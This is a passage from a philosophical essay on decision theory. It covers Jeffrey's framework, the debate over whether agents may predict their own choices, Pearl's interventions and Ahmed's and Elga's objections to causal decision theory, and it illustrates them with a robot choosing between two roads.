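Broome explains why the older theories need such prospects. To build a gamble, a theorist attaches prizes to events, which can require imagining causal connections that don't exist. For example, the agent may have to consider a gamble that yields fine weather tomorrow if a coin lands heads. Jeffrey's agent combines prospects only with "or", "and" and "not". "It is fine tomorrow or the coin lands heads" has whatever probability the agent's actual beliefs give it, so nobody has to imagine that the coin affects the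 weather. Jeffrey thought the theory's main virtue was that it relies neither on gambles nor on "any other causal notion".

In one of the nine functions that the robot had to rank in Savage's framework, the robot gets stuck if the short road is dry and has a quick trip if it is flooded. The nearest thing in Jeffrey's algebra is the proposition "either the road is dry and I get stuck in the water, or it is flooded and I have a quick trip on it". The robot is certain that this is false, and Bolker advises leaving such propositions out. His axioms in fact require this, because if $B$ had probability zero, "$A$ or $B$" would be exactly as desirable as $A$ and could not rank between $A$ and $B$.

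Leaving out the impossible prospects has a price. Savage's theorem gives exactly one probability function, and Bolker's usually gives infinitely many. Given one pair of functions that fits the agent's preferences, every other pair has the form

$$P'(A) = P(A)\,\big(c\,\mathrm{des}(A) + d\big), \qquad \mathrm{des}'(A) = \frac{a\,\mathrm{des}(A) + b}{c\,\mathrm{des}(A) + d}$$

The constants must keep every probability positive, make the probabilities add up to 1, and satisfy $ad - bc > 0$, which preserves the order of the ranking. Suppose nothing in the robot's algebra is worse than 0 or better than 10. Then the constants $a = 1.6$, $b = 0$, $c = 0.125$ and $d = 0.35$ are allowed, and they turn the robot's original numbers into quite different ones:

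| | Original numbers | Transformed numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of going short | 0.40 | 0.34 |
| Probability of a flood | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| Probability of a flood given going short | 0.60 | 0.25 |
| Desirability of going short | 4 | 7.5 |
| Desirability of going long | 6 | 8.7 |

An observer who knew all the robot's preferences among propositions could not tell which probabilities and values were right, because halving the probability of a flood and raising the value of the slow trip would produce the same ranking. Savage could separate the two sets of numbers by asking the robot about more gambles, but the robot would think many of them impossible. These unrealistic acts are part of what makes the probability unique in his framework.

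*Jeffrey, Richard Carl*, an encyclopedia entry on his life and work, reports that Jeffrey welcomed this result. He thought most beliefs and desires were imprecise and that the uniqueness in other theories was spurious. But if the desirabilities have no upper or lower limit, then $c$ must be 0 and the probability is unique. Savage's approach rules out such desirabilities, because someone could combine better and better prizes into a gamble of infinite value. Jeffrey's agent can't form that gamble, since it can't attach prizes to probabilities at will.

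Imprecision is more of a problem for someone who wants to use the causal rule. With the original numbers, that rule gave the short road a value of 7 and the long road 6. With the transformed numbers, the short road gets 0.85 × 10 = 8.5 and the long road 8.7, so the rule now recommends the long road. The evidential recommendation is the same in both cases. A causal decision theorist can still use Jeffrey's propositions, but needs another way to fix the probabilities, such as starting with the robot's judgments of which events are more likely as well as its preferences.

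### The four readings again

Reading (a), that the model has no propositions about the agent's own acts, is false of this framework. "I go short" is a proposition with a probability of 0.4, and it belongs to the same algebra as the flood. With the table of four propositions, the modeller can also treat the flood as an event and keep its correlation with the robot's choice, which Savage's framework does not allow.

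Reading (b) also fails in its plain form, because nobody gives the robot a function from roads to outcomes. The robot works out the value of each road by conditioning on taking it. This is also the basic reply to Demski and Garrabrant's puzzle about Emmy, who will perform only one of the acts she considers. She considers an act by looking at the part of her probability in which she performs it and asking how good things are there. She can do this without viewing the world from outside, because each such part belongs to her beliefs about the one world she lives in. However, each act must have a positive probability, a condition that critics later emphasized. Jeffrey's formula can also be applied to bad conditional probabilities, so if the robot's 0.6 is a wild guess, the value of 4 is no more reliable than that guess.

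The strong form of reading (c), on which the agent's beliefs leave out the prediction, fails too, because the manager's forecast is one more proposition in the algebra, correlated with "I go short". Whether the robot should use that correlation when it chooses is a question about the decision rule. Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, notes that David Lewis's version of causal decision theory gives probabilities to acts just as Jeffrey does, and that evidential and causal decision theory disagree only about how to evaluate the acts.

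Broome goes further and separates desirability from choice altogether. He imagines a government deciding whether to expand the money supply when the public has probably foreseen its decision. If people don't expect an expansion, expanding raises employment and holding back changes nothing. If they do expect one, expanding brings inflation and holding back brings a depression. Expanding is better in either case, so Broome, like most economists who have written on the problem, thinks the government should expand. Jeffrey's formula favours holding back, since that would be evidence that the public expected no expansion. Broome thinks the formula is wrong about what to do but right about what would be good, because we should be pleased to learn that the government was going to hold back. On this view, Jeffrey has described how an agent inside the world values the ways the world might turn out,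 but we still need a theory of choice.

Jeffrey's framework does little to address reading (d). If propositions are sets of worlds, two logically equivalent sentences express the same proposition, so the agent can't believe one and doubt the other. An atomless algebra also contains infinitely many propositions, too many for any robot to store. Jeffrey did not expect real people to have a definite probability for each one. In *Decision* he compares probabilities to ordinary yes-or-no opinions, which people have about some matters and not others. The agent therefore needs fewer opinions, but the ones it has must still fit together without logical mistakes.

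### Which propositions the agent can make true

The robot ranks "I go short and the road is dry" highest, with a desirability of 10. Among the propositions discussed here, "The short road is dry" comes next at 6.9, above both acts. If the robot could make its top-ranked proposition true, it would make the short road dry and drive down it. It can't control whether the road is dry, so it needs a list of the propositions it can make true. Neither the algebra nor the probability and desirability functions provide this list.

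Skyrms (1990), in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision*, counts this as the return of one of Savage's distinctions. To apply Jeffrey's theory to a problem, someone must pick out a set of mutually exclusive propositions that the agent has the power to make true, and Skyrms says this takes causal judgment. If so, applying the theory requires causal notions even though its mathematics does not. The encyclopedia entry *Decision Theory* agrees that only their content distinguishes acts from other propositions, as though the agent were assessing its own options from a third-person point of view. It calls this arguably a weakness if the aim is to model the agent's own perspective, but says it may have no consequences.

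Jeffrey treated the list as the agent's own opinion. In *Frameworks for preference* he asks only that the agent choose one of the highest-ranked prospects among those it takes to be options. An observation by Skyrms supports this view. If the robot is deciding tonight whether to charge its battery, "I take the short road tomorrow" is a possible consequence. Tomorrow morning it will be an option, and by the evening it will be part of the state of the world. Only the proposition's role changes, so "option" looks more like a temporary label than a boundary between two kinds of thing. But the label still carries information about what the robot controls, and the robot would choose badly without it.

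Lepage (2001), in *Qu'est-ce qu'un acte jugé faisable ?*, tried to recover the label from the agent's probabilities and desires. He proposed that an agent considers an act feasible only if the agent would be nearly certain of it on the assumption of having decided on it. Someone whose car starts half the time is therefore deciding whether to *try* to drive. He added that deciding on the act must make it more probable than deciding against it would. Lepage recognized that these conditions count too many things as feasible acts. A security chief may believe that hijackers will spare their passengers if he frees some prisoners and kill them if he doesn't. "The passengers survive" then meets both conditions, although it is doubtful that the chief would be performing that act. The conditions also use the probabilities the agent would have after making a decision, so they presuppose that the agent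 already knows what it can decide.

In *Decision*, Jeffrey tried to identify options by how probabilities change during deliberation. Someone facing a decision expects changes in the probabilities of the options to change the other probabilities. Suppose the robot keeps its conditional probability of a flood at 0.6 given the short road and 0.1 otherwise. If its act credence for the short road rises from 0.4 to 1, its overall probability of a flood rises from 0.3 to 0.6. Jeffrey suggested that to treat one thing as promoting another is to hold conditional probabilities fixed in this way. By that test, the robot would be treating its choice as a cause of the flood, even though the manager set the sluice last night.

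## 1977 to 2023: may an agent predict its own choice?

If the robot's conditional probabilities of a flood stay at 0.6 and 0.1, its overall probability of a flood rises with $p$, its credence that it will take the short road:

$$P(\text{flood}) = 0.1 + 0.5p$$

The causal value of the short road is 10 times the probability that it is dry:

$$U(\text{short}) = 10\,(0.9 - 0.5p) = 9 - 5p$$

| Credence $p$ in going short | Probability of flood | Causal value of short | Value of long |
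|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 9 | 6 |
| 0.4 | 0.3 | 7 | 6 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 6 | 6 |
| 1 | 0.6 | 4 | 6 |

The causal rule favors the short road only when $p$ is below 0.6. It recommended the short road earlier because it used the overall figure of 0.3, which assumes that $p$ is 0.4. If a robot became sure that it would follow this advice, its $p$ would be 1, and the causal rule would then favor the long road. The evidential values are 4 and 6 at every $p$ between 0 and 1.

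Some philosophers say the robot should have no $p$ at all while it is deciding. They defend a version of reading (c) in which the agent's choice is exempt only from the agent's own predictions.

### The case for a ban

In 1977 the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn proposed that a decision model should contain no probabilities for the acts the agent is choosing between. He later wrote in *Reversing 30 Years of Discussion* that he had found this principle more or less explicit in all the literature except Jeffrey's theory. The philosopher Isaac Levi defended a similar principle under the slogan "deliberation crowds out prediction". Levi's principle only rules out agents predicting the choice they are currently making. Other people may predict that choice, and agents may predict their own later choices.

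Rabinowicz (2002), in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, separates two theses. The weak thesis is that a deliberating agent gives none of its options a probability of 0 or 1. The strong thesis is that it gives them no probabilities at all. Giving an option a probability of $p = 0.4$ violates only the strong thesis.

One of Spohn's arguments is that an agent's credences about its own acts play no part in choice. Agents choose the act they like most, and how much they like an act depends on what they expect it to lead to, not on how probable the act is. Nobody could infer that probability from the agent's choices or preferences, so Spohn concludes that a model of those choices and preferences should leave it out.

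His other argument is about bets. Suppose a bet costs $C$ and pays $S$ if a certain proposition is true. If an agent is equally willing to buy or sell the bet, then $C/S$ is the agent's *betting rate* for the proposition. Someone who thinks 90 is a fair price for a bet that pays 200 has a betting rate of 0.45. Many theorists have identified a person's probabilities with that person's betting rates.

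Now suppose the robot can bet on its own choice, and values the short road at 4 and the long road at 6. A bet on "I go short" costs 10 and pays 15. The robot buys it and goes short, because the 5 it gains from the bet plus 4 from the road is more than 6. A second bet on the same proposition costs 2 and pays 3. The robot declines this one, because buying it and going short would yield only 1 + 4 = 5. Both bets have the same ratio of price to prize, two to three, but the robot accepts one and refuses the other. Its decision depends on the net gain, $S - C$, so it has no betting rate for "I go short" and, if probabilities are betting rates, no probability for that proposition.

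Levi also argues from bets, but he reaches the ban by another route. Offer the robot a bet that costs 0.99 and pays 1 if it takes the long road. It now has four options:

| Option | Value |
|---|---|
| Buy the bet and go long | 6.01 |
| Refuse the bet and go long | 6 |
| Refuse the bet and go short | 4 |
| Buy the bet and go short | 3.01 |

The robot should buy the bet and go long at any price below 1, so its betting rate for "I go long" is 1. If that is also its probability, the robot is certain that it will go long. But Levi holds that an act is an option only if the agent thinks it might perform it, so the short road is no longer an option. The robot's only remaining option is the best one, and the principles of rational choice have nothing to rule out. Levi wants those principles to be able to rule out some options, so he gives up the act credence.

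In *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, Levi (2007) says that he never claimed an agent's credences about its own choice were incoherent. An agent may have them, but they are a "useless epiphenomenon" in deliberation, because the purpose of a probability is to help determine expected values.

### What bets on oneself can measure

Rabinowicz objects that someone can be willing to do two things together without being willing to do one regardless of whether they do the other. A motorist behind a slow vehicle may be willing to swerve and accelerate, but won't accelerate if he doubts that he will swerve. Similarly, a robot with any real doubt that it will go long may refuse to risk 0.99 to gain 0.01.

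Levi replies that his example leaves no room for such doubt. "Buy the bet and go long" is one of the robot's options, so the robot must believe that it would do both if it chose to. If the robot considers the bet separately, as though it had no control over which road it takes, it isn't deliberating about the road.

That reply protects the four-option table, but not the step from betting rates to probabilities. Hájek gives an example in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* (2016). He is confident that he will fall asleep tonight, but if a bet paid him a million dollars for falling asleep, he would be much less confident, because he would lie awake worrying about it. He obviously had some degree of confidence before anyone offered him the bet. Eriksson and Rabinowicz conclude more generally, in *The interference problem for the betting interpretation of degrees of belief*, that a degree of belief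 isn't the same as a betting rate, because a bet can interfere with the proposition it is about. Levi's argument depends on equating the two, as he acknowledges.

Rabinowicz describes a betting arrangement that would reveal $p$ without changing it. The robot commits to a bet on "I go short" at a stated price, without knowing whether it will have to buy the bet or sell it. If it has no idea which, the commitment gives it no new motive to take either road. If it also judges each option by its lowest expected value, it will accept the commitment only at a price equal to $p$ times the prize. Rabinowicz concedes that people are rarely this ignorant about a bet they have agreed to, so the method is hardly practical, but it does connect act credences with betting.

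Hájek has a separate answer to Levi's worry about empty principles. A robot that is certain it will choose rationally might still not know which road is the rational one until it has done the calculation, and until then both roads are live possibilities. If the robot saw the answer at once, it would have nothing to deliberate about, and the slogan should be "rationality crowds out deliberation". Levi's conclusion therefore fits an agent that never has to work anything out, much like the logically omniscient agent of reading (d).

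### What the robot needs $p$ for

Spohn's claim that act credences play no role in choosing is true of Savage's theory but less clearly true of Jeffrey's. Jeffrey's definition of conditional probability divides by the probability of the act, but Rabinowicz points out that an evidential theorist could take the conditional probabilities as basic and assign no probability to the act. The robot would still have its conditional probabilities of 0.6 and 0.1, which are the only probabilities the evidential rule needs.

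The causal rule also needs the overall probability of a flood, 0.3, and the robot's $p$ of 0.4 followed from that and the two conditional probabilities. A ban on $p$ must therefore also cover the 0.3, and the robot's probability for every other event that it thinks is correlated with its choice. In one of Hájek's examples, he is choosing between holidays in Italy and Iraq, and believes that his wife will be worried if and only if he goes to Iraq. The ban would forbid him to have any credence that she will be worried while he is deciding. Hájek also argues that causal decision theorists need act credences whenever an agent's acts are correlated with the facts about what those acts would cause.

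Levi accepts that the ban on an agent predicting its own choice extends to other predictions, and he counts this against both causal decision theory and Jeffrey's theory. The theories he still accepts evaluate an option by the probabilities of its consequences given that option, so the robot takes the long road.

Spohn's early models lead to a different result because they treat acts as having no causes within the model and as probabilistically independent of everything they do not influence. The modeller then enters a single probability for the flood, say 0.3, instead of 0.6 and 0.1, and the short road is worth 7. Someone using only this model could not discover that the recommendation would change if the robot became more than 60 percent confident of following it.

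James Joyce, a defender of causal decision theory, deals with this instability by using an agent's credences about its own acts. His *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory* (2009) discusses a case by Andy Egan in which you could improve your country by shooting its king, but he will have you tortured if you miss. Some people have a brain lesion that makes them more likely to shoot and certain to miss. At first you think you probably don't have the lesion, so shooting looks better. But deciding to shoot would be evidence that you have it.

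In Joyce's view, the causal rule specifies how to evaluate your acts at each moment, but you shouldn't act on an evaluation until it uses all the available evidence about what your acts would cause, including evidence about what you are likely to do. The evaluation must also be compatible with confidence that you will choose an act it ranks best.

The robot with a $p$ of 0.4 fails the second condition, since it values the short road at 7 but thinks it will probably take the long one. It should treat its preference for the short road as evidence that it will take it. On a model of deliberation that Joyce takes from Skyrms, the robot repeatedly updates $p$ by multiplying it by the value of the short road and dividing by the average value of the two roads, weighted by its credence that it will take each. The first step gives 0.4 × 7 / 6.4, or about 0.44. The probability of a flood rises to about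 0.32, and the value of the short road falls to about 6.8. The next step gives about 0.47. $p$ approaches 0.6, where both roads are worth 6, and Joyce would then allow the robot to take either.

The figure of 0.6 depends on which beliefs stay fixed as $p$ changes. These steps hold fixed the probability of a flood given each road, but Joyce also considers holding fixed the probability of each act given the state of the world. In the original table, the robot takes the short road with probability 0.8 if that road is flooded and about 0.23 if it is dry. If those numbers stay fixed, the two roads tie when $p$ is about 0.46. Joyce associates the first policy with agents who think the past doesn't restrict their choices, and the second with agents who see their choices as partly effects of the past. He leans towards the second, but says he has no principled argument against the first.

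### The agent's own point of view

As Hájek quotes him, Huw Price defends the ban by saying that from the agent's own point of view, there is no evidence about how the agent will choose. Price takes this idea from the philosopher Frank Ramsey, who called his present action "an ultimate and the only ultimate contingency".

Hájek thinks this is backwards, because people usually know how they have chosen in similar situations and can notice a slight inclination towards one option before anybody else could. Price says that agents have a special authority about their own acts, which overrides ordinary predictions. Hájek takes that as a reason for onlookers, rather than the agent, to do without credences about the choice. Joyce (2007), in *Are Newcomb problems really decisions?*, also gives the agent a special position without ruling out such credences. He argues that deliberating agents can create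 evidence about their own acts that outweighs any earlier correlation between those acts and the state of the world.

Hájek adds that the ban makes credences behave strangely. You could have a credence at lunchtime about which wine you will order tonight, lose it when you start reading the wine list, and get it back once you have decided, without learning anything that explains the loss. Liu and Price (2019), in *Heart of DARCness*, answer that such gaps are common. When an airport arrivals board is refreshing, it may keep a record of the old arrival time, but travellers should wait for the new one. A detective who was 75 percent sure that the butler did it, and is now thinking over new evidence, isn't accurately described as 75 percent sure. On their account, deliberating is likewise updating one's view of what one will do.

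*Prediction and Decision* (2026) bases the defensible part of the ban on predicting one's own choice on *transparency*. If someone asks whether you believe it will rain, you normally think about the weather, not about your own mind. In the same way, a person deciding whether to go for a walk thinks about the reasons for and against going. The paper illustrates the difference between predicting and deciding with a volunteer whose behaviour neuroscientists control through a chip in the brain. The neuroscientists say they will send the volunteer for a walk at lunchtime, so the volunteer predicts the walk. A volunteer who decided to go for a walk would also form a view of the future, but would base it on reasons for walking and not on evidence about what was likely.

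In *Ramsey and Joyce on deliberation and prediction* (2018), Liu and Price argue that the ban holds on Ramsey's account, which defines credences by how they guide action. They concede that it fails if a trivial extension of the account gives "credence" a broader meaning, and they think much of the dispute with Joyce is about words. They may be right, but the calculation still uses $p$, whatever we call it. If the robot's 0.4 is only an outdated record, the 0.3 that the causal rule calculated from it is outdated too.

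### Spohn's reflexive models

Spohn later allowed agents to think about the causes of their own choices, and this led him to change his mind about Newcomb's problem. In an ordinary causal graph of the problem, the agent's act and the prediction each have an arrow to the money. Spohn adds a node for the *decision situation*, meaning the agent's beliefs and desires and the resulting intention. He calls a model with this node *reflexive*.

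Spohn introduces the idea with Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle. A scientist will pay you $10,000 if a brain scan shows that by midnight tonight you intend to drink a toxin at noon tomorrow. The toxin would make you ill for a few hours. You get the money even if you don't drink it. By noon you would have no reason to drink, so it seems you can't sincerely form the intention tonight. Spohn answers that you can really decide tonight, where deciding includes refusing to reconsider. Your decision situation then causes both the result of the scan and tomorrow's drinking. The best decision is to drink, because the money is worth more to you than avoiding the illness.

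Spohn treats Newcomb's problem in the same way. If the agent's decision situation caused both the prediction and the choice, the agent should choose one box. When Spohn removes the decision situation to return to an ordinary model, he keeps an arrow from the act to the earlier prediction. The arrow represents their common cause, the decision situation, and doesn't mean that the act changes the past.

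He maintains that this is still causal decision theory. If a gene caused both lung cancer and the desire to smoke, and smoking were otherwise harmless, he would tell people with the desire to go ahead and smoke. But if the desire itself caused cancer, it would be better not to have the desire, and so not to smoke.

The reflexive model contains probabilities for the agent's acts, because the agent knows its own decision situation and can infer what it will do. Spohn then removes these probabilities in the reduced model, which determines the best act. So an agent can predict its own acts, but the predictions still play no part in its choice.

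Spohn admits that the weak point is his assumption that the agent has decided before the prediction, since people usually first hear about Newcomb's boxes when they are standing in front of them. He suggests that they may have been committed to one box all along, much as people believe that there are no polar bears in Africa before anyone asks. The robot's case depends on what the manager read in its program last night. If the program already contained the decision, Spohn's model gives the short road a value of 4 and the robot takes the long road. If the program contained only what the robot would use to decide this morning, the prediction and the decision have an earlier common cause, and the result may be different.

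### Self-knowledge during deliberation

Ellery Eells considered that second arrangement in the early 1980s. He was defending evidential decision theory, but he wanted it to recommend two-boxing. Huttegger explains the idea with an imaginary tickle that you feel in your little finger exactly when the million is in the box. Once you know whether you feel it, your choice gives you no further evidence about the money. Eells thought that rational agents always know their own beliefs and desires, and that this knowledge, which philosophers call a *metatickle*, has the same effect. Whatever the predictor relied on can influence a rational agent's choice only through the agent's beliefs and desires. When the agent knows what these are, its choice is no longer evidence about the prediction, so the evidential and causal rules recommend the same choice.

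Jeffrey gave a version of this defence in which the agent acts on the beliefs and desires it has at the end of deliberation. Neither he nor Eells at first described in detail how deliberation would get there. Skyrms did, and found that it might not. In his model, the agent's credence moves continuously towards whichever act currently has the higher evidential value. If the conditional probabilities stay fixed, the agent nearly always ends up taking one box. But if the correlation between choice and prediction fades as the agent becomes certain of what it will do, an agent moving towards one-boxing will reach a point, short of certainty, at which the two acts have equal value. Deliberation stops there, with the agent almost sure that it will take one box and the correlation still partly in place.

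Huttegger thinks Skyrms was wrong to make the loss of correlation depend on certainty about the act, because an agent can finish deliberating without being certain. In Huttegger's model, the two conditional probabilities keep moving towards each other as long as they differ, however confident the agent is about what it will do. Deliberation therefore no longer stops when the two acts tie in value. The correlation keeps shrinking, two-boxing becomes the better act, and an agent that was leaning towards one box starts to lean towards two. From almost every starting point, the evidential agent becomes certain that it will take both boxes.

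The same process would make the two rules agree without settling which road the robot should take. If both conditional probabilities of a flood move to a common value $q$, the short road is better under either rule only if $q$ is below 0.4. In Newcomb's problem the common value doesn't matter, because two-boxing is better at any $q$.

Huttegger claims that deliberation removes the correlation for agents who act with *integrity*, meaning that their choices depend only on their beliefs, their desires and a decision rule they endorse. It can fail to do so for agents who think the predictor knows something about how they choose that they can't find out by reflection. The robot may well be in this position, since the manager has read its program and the robot may not have worked out what the program will do.

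David Lewis had objected to Eells that decision theory should also advise agents who don't fully know themselves. Huttegger replies that we should compare two theories in their best versions, with agents who can supply the information the theories require. That is reasonable for comparing theories, but it leaves the reconciliation least secure for an agent that somebody else understands better than it understands itself.

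### A boundary drawn on purpose

Like Skyrms, Levi thought that whether a proposition counts as an act depends on the decision problem. He read Savage's distinction as a restriction on which propositions get probabilities in a given problem. On this view, the ban is an agent boundary that the theorist purposely draws around one choice for as long as the deliberation lasts. "I go short" is still a proposition about the world, so the manager can give it a probability, and the robot could have given it one yesterday.

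The boundary is meant to keep the choice open, so that a theory of rational choice has something to recommend and something to reject. The weak thesis is enough for that. A robot with a $p$ of 0.4 can still take either road, and it need not treat the 0.4 as a reason for taking one of them or as a forecast it can't overturn. The strong thesis removes more than this purpose requires. It takes away $p$, which a robot that uses the causal rule needs to check whether the advice to go short would still be good if it expected to follow it.

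## 1978 to 2024: causal decision theory and choices treated as interventions

The causal rule uses the same overall probability of a flood for both roads, as if taking the short road were no evidence about the water on it. Causal decision theorists have justified this step in several ways since 1978. The main versions of their theory keep Jeffrey's idea that acts are propositions and change only what it means to suppose that one of them is true.

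### Supposing an act

Gibbard and Harper (1981), in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, a paper that dates from 1978, start from the thought that someone weighing a major decision should ask what would happen if they performed each act. The answers are *counterfactuals*, such as "if I were to take the short road, it would be flooded". In a 1972 letter to David Lewis, Robert Stalnaker had proposed using the probabilities of these conditionals in place of conditional probabilities. If $A > S_i$ means "if I did $A$, then $S_i$ would obtain", the utility of $A$ is

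$$U(A) = \sum_i P(A > S_i)\, u(A \,\&\, S_i)$$

Stalnaker counted such a conditional as true if $S_i$ holds in the nearest possible world in which the agent does $A$. In the nearest world where the robot goes short, the manager left the sluice as it actually is. "If I went short, the road would be flooded" is therefore true exactly when the road is flooded, and its probability is 0.3.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out a difficulty with chancy acts. If nobody tosses a coin, it may be neither true that it would have landed heads nor true that it would have landed tails, and then the probabilities in the formula don't add up to 1. In 1981 Lewis replaced the conditionals with *dependency hypotheses*. A dependency hypothesis specifies, as fully as possible, how the things the agent cares about do and do not depend causally on what it does now. One of them might be that tossing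 the coin would give heads a chance of one half. With $K_1, K_2, \dots$ for the dependency hypotheses, Lewis's formula is

$$U(A) = \sum_i P(K_i)\, u(K_i \,\&\, A)$$

The formula looks like Savage's, but its states must be hypotheses about causal dependence, so the modeller can no longer choose freely between the robot's two-state and three-state tables. The robot has to use the states "dry whatever I do" and "flooded whatever I do", which give the short road a value of 7.

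In 1999 James Joyce showed that the evidential and causal rules are two cases of one theory, and proved a representation theorem that covers both. Each rule starts with the agent's probability function $P$ and transforms it into $P_A$, the agent's probabilities on the supposition that it does $A$:

$$U(A) = \sum_i P_A(S_i)\, u(A \,\&\, S_i)$$

The rules differ only in how they get from $P$ to $P_A$. Evidential supposition is ordinary conditioning, which discards the worlds where the agent doesn't do $A$ and scales up the probabilities of the rest. Causal supposition, or *imaging*, moves the probability of each discarded world to worlds where the agent does $A$ and everything the agent can't influence stays the same.

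| Proposition | Robot's probability | Supposing "short" evidentially | Supposing "short" causally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short, flooded | 0.24 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Short, dry | 0.16 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Long, flooded | 0.06 | 0 | 0 |
| Long, dry | 0.54 | 0 | 0 |

In the last column, the 0.06 has been added to the 0.24, and the 0.54 to the 0.16. Fusco's *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist* (2023) illustrates the difference with a watch. Learning that you own a Rolex is evidence that you are rich, but buying one would make you poorer.

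### Cutting the arrow into the act

The computer scientist Judea Pearl gives causal supposition a mechanical form. His 1996 lecture *The Art and Science of Cause and Effect*, the epilogue to his book *Causality* (Pearl 2009), describes a circuit with two parts. One doubles its input, so $Y = 2X$, and the other adds one, so $Z = Y + 1$. Setting $Y$ to 0 from outside the circuit disconnects it from $X$. To predict the result, we replace the equation for $Y$ with $Y = 0$ and leave the other equation alone, which gives $Z = 1$. Pearl calls this surgery on the equations and writes it with the operator *do*. The probability of rain is high given that we *see* wet grass, but given $do(\text{wet grass})$ it is just the unconditional probability of rain, because hosing the lawn doesn't change the weather.

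In a causal graph of the robot's problem, arrows run from the robot's program to the manager's forecast, then to the sluice and the water on the short road, in that order. Another arrow runs from the program to the robot's choice. The choice and the water both have arrows to the payoff. To evaluate the short road, we cut the arrow from the program to the choice and set the choice to "short", but we keep the arrow from the program to the forecast.

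Suppose for simplicity that there are two kinds of program. A bold program always takes the short road and a cautious one always takes the long road. The robot doesn't know which kind it has, and gives "bold" a probability of 0.4. The manager floods the short road with probability 0.6 for a bold program and 0.1 for a cautious one. Then

$$P(\text{flood} \mid do(\text{short})) = 0.4 \times 0.6 + 0.6 \times 0.1 = 0.3$$

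and the short road is again worth 7. But only 1.6 of that comes from the case where the program is bold. The other 5.4 comes from a robot that has a cautious program and takes the short road anyway, which none of the robots in this example would do. (Researchers in agent foundations later made such impossible situations one of their main complaints.)

The graph shows why only the weak form of reading (c) fits causal decision theory. The robot's model includes the arrow from the program to the choice, so the theory doesn't represent the agent as uncaused. It cuts that arrow, and so ignores an act's causes, only when it compares the act with the alternatives.

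Pearl draws much the same distinction in an example about taxes. While economists collect data for a model, governments raise and lower taxes in response to economic conditions and political pressure, so the tax rate has causes inside the model. An official who wants to compare two tax rates must compare them under the same conditions, which means removing the model's link from those conditions to the rate. The official can do this and still believe that governments' actions have causes.

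Pearl also concedes that this method stops working if the model includes the entire universe. In that case, "causality disappears because interventions disappear", since nothing is left outside to intervene. He is answering Bertrand Russell, who argued in 1913 that advanced sciences have no use for causes because the equations of physics run equally well in both directions. Scientists can still talk about causes because they study one piece of the universe and treat the rest as background. Pearl illustrates this with a drawing by Descartes of a hand and an eye, which he divides in two ways. If we look only at the object, the moving hand changes the angle of a light ray, but if we look only at the brain, the light ray makes the hand move.

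On Pearl's account, an intervention needs a boundary, though it can be a modest one. An engineer can work out what would happen if she overrode the robot's steering by using its graph, because she is outside the graph. The case is harder when the robot uses the graph to make its own choice. The robot's program then sets the choice, and that program is already in the graph, but the calculation has removed the arrow from the program to the choice.

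Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald (2025), in *What is causal about causal models and representations?*, make the general point that a causal model predicts nothing about real actions until someone decides which actions count as which interventions. The engineer's override is a good match for $do(\text{short})$. Whether an ordinary choice by the robot is a good match is a further question, and the graph can't answer it. (Schwarz has since offered an explanation of why an agent's own choices would look like interventions to it.)

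### A bet on the past

Leaving out an act's causes does little harm as long as the agent's other beliefs are still consistent without them. The philosopher Arif Ahmed found cases where those beliefs become inconsistent. In these cases, the agent believes in *determinism*, the doctrine that the past and the laws of nature together settle everything that happens, including what the agent does next.

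In *Causal Decision Theory is false*, a draft of a paper Ahmed published in 2014, Suzie has to take one of two bets on whether the state of the world yesterday was such as to cause her to take Bet 2 now.

| | Yesterday's state causes her to take Bet 2 | It doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | wins $10 | loses $1 |
| Bet 2 | wins $1 | loses $10 |

Suzie can't affect yesterday, and Bet 1 is better by $9 in each column, so causal decision theory seems to recommend Bet 1. But Suzie believes in determinism. If she takes Bet 1, then yesterday's state didn't cause her to take Bet 2, and she loses a dollar. If she takes Bet 2, she wins a dollar. She is certain she can't win the $10 prize that makes Bet 1 attractive. Ahmed thinks she should obviously take Bet 2.

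Schwarz disagrees, and objects first to the wording. "The past is such as to cause me to take Bet 2" implies that I take Bet 2, and I can influence whether I do. The proposition therefore isn't entirely about the past, and a causal decision theorist doesn't have to treat it as fixed.

*Confession of a causal decision theorist* (Elga 2021) closes this gap. Let $D$ be the proposition that a particular deterministic theory gives the true laws of nature. Let $H$ be the proposition that the world at the start of 1900 was in one of the states that, according to $D$, lead to your raising your hand now. $H$ is only about 1900, and it could be true even if you kept your hand down, provided that $D$ was false. Suppose you greatly prefer $H$ to be true and slightly prefer not to raise your hand. This has the structure of Newcomb's problem, with 1900 in the role of the opaque box. Keeping your hand down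 is better by the same small amount whatever happened in 1900, so anyone who takes both of Newcomb's boxes for that reason should keep their hand down.

### A bet on the laws

Elga's other case, which he adapts from a 2013 paper by Ahmed, is simpler. Suppose the robot is 90 percent confident in $D$. It can raise its arm to bet that $D$ is true or keep its arm down to bet that $D$ is false. It wins one unit if it is right and nothing otherwise. It seems obvious that the robot should raise its arm, since it is 90 percent sure of $D$ and can't affect the laws of nature.

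A causal decision theorist would like to give both of these answers, but Elga proves that no theory of the kind Joyce described can do so if it uses the same $P$ and the same method of supposition in both cases. Write $P_{\text{up}}$ and $P_{\text{down}}$ for the robot's probabilities on the supposition that it raises its arm or keeps it down. If the arm goes up and $D$ is true, then $H$ must be true, so $D$ is at most as probable as $H$ under $P_{\text{up}}$. If the arm stays down and $H$ is true, then $D$ must be false, so $H$ is at most as probable as not-$D$ under $P_{\text{down}}$. For the robot to keep its arm down in the bet on 1900 however large the big prize and however small the little one, raising the arm must not make $H$ more probable. Putting these together gives

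$$P_{\text{up}}(D) \;\le\; P_{\text{up}}(H) \;\le\; P_{\text{down}}(H) \;\le\; P_{\text{down}}(\text{not-}D)$$

The first number is the robot's chance of winning the bet on the laws if it raises its arm, and the last is its chance of winning if it doesn't, so raising its arm can't be the better bet.

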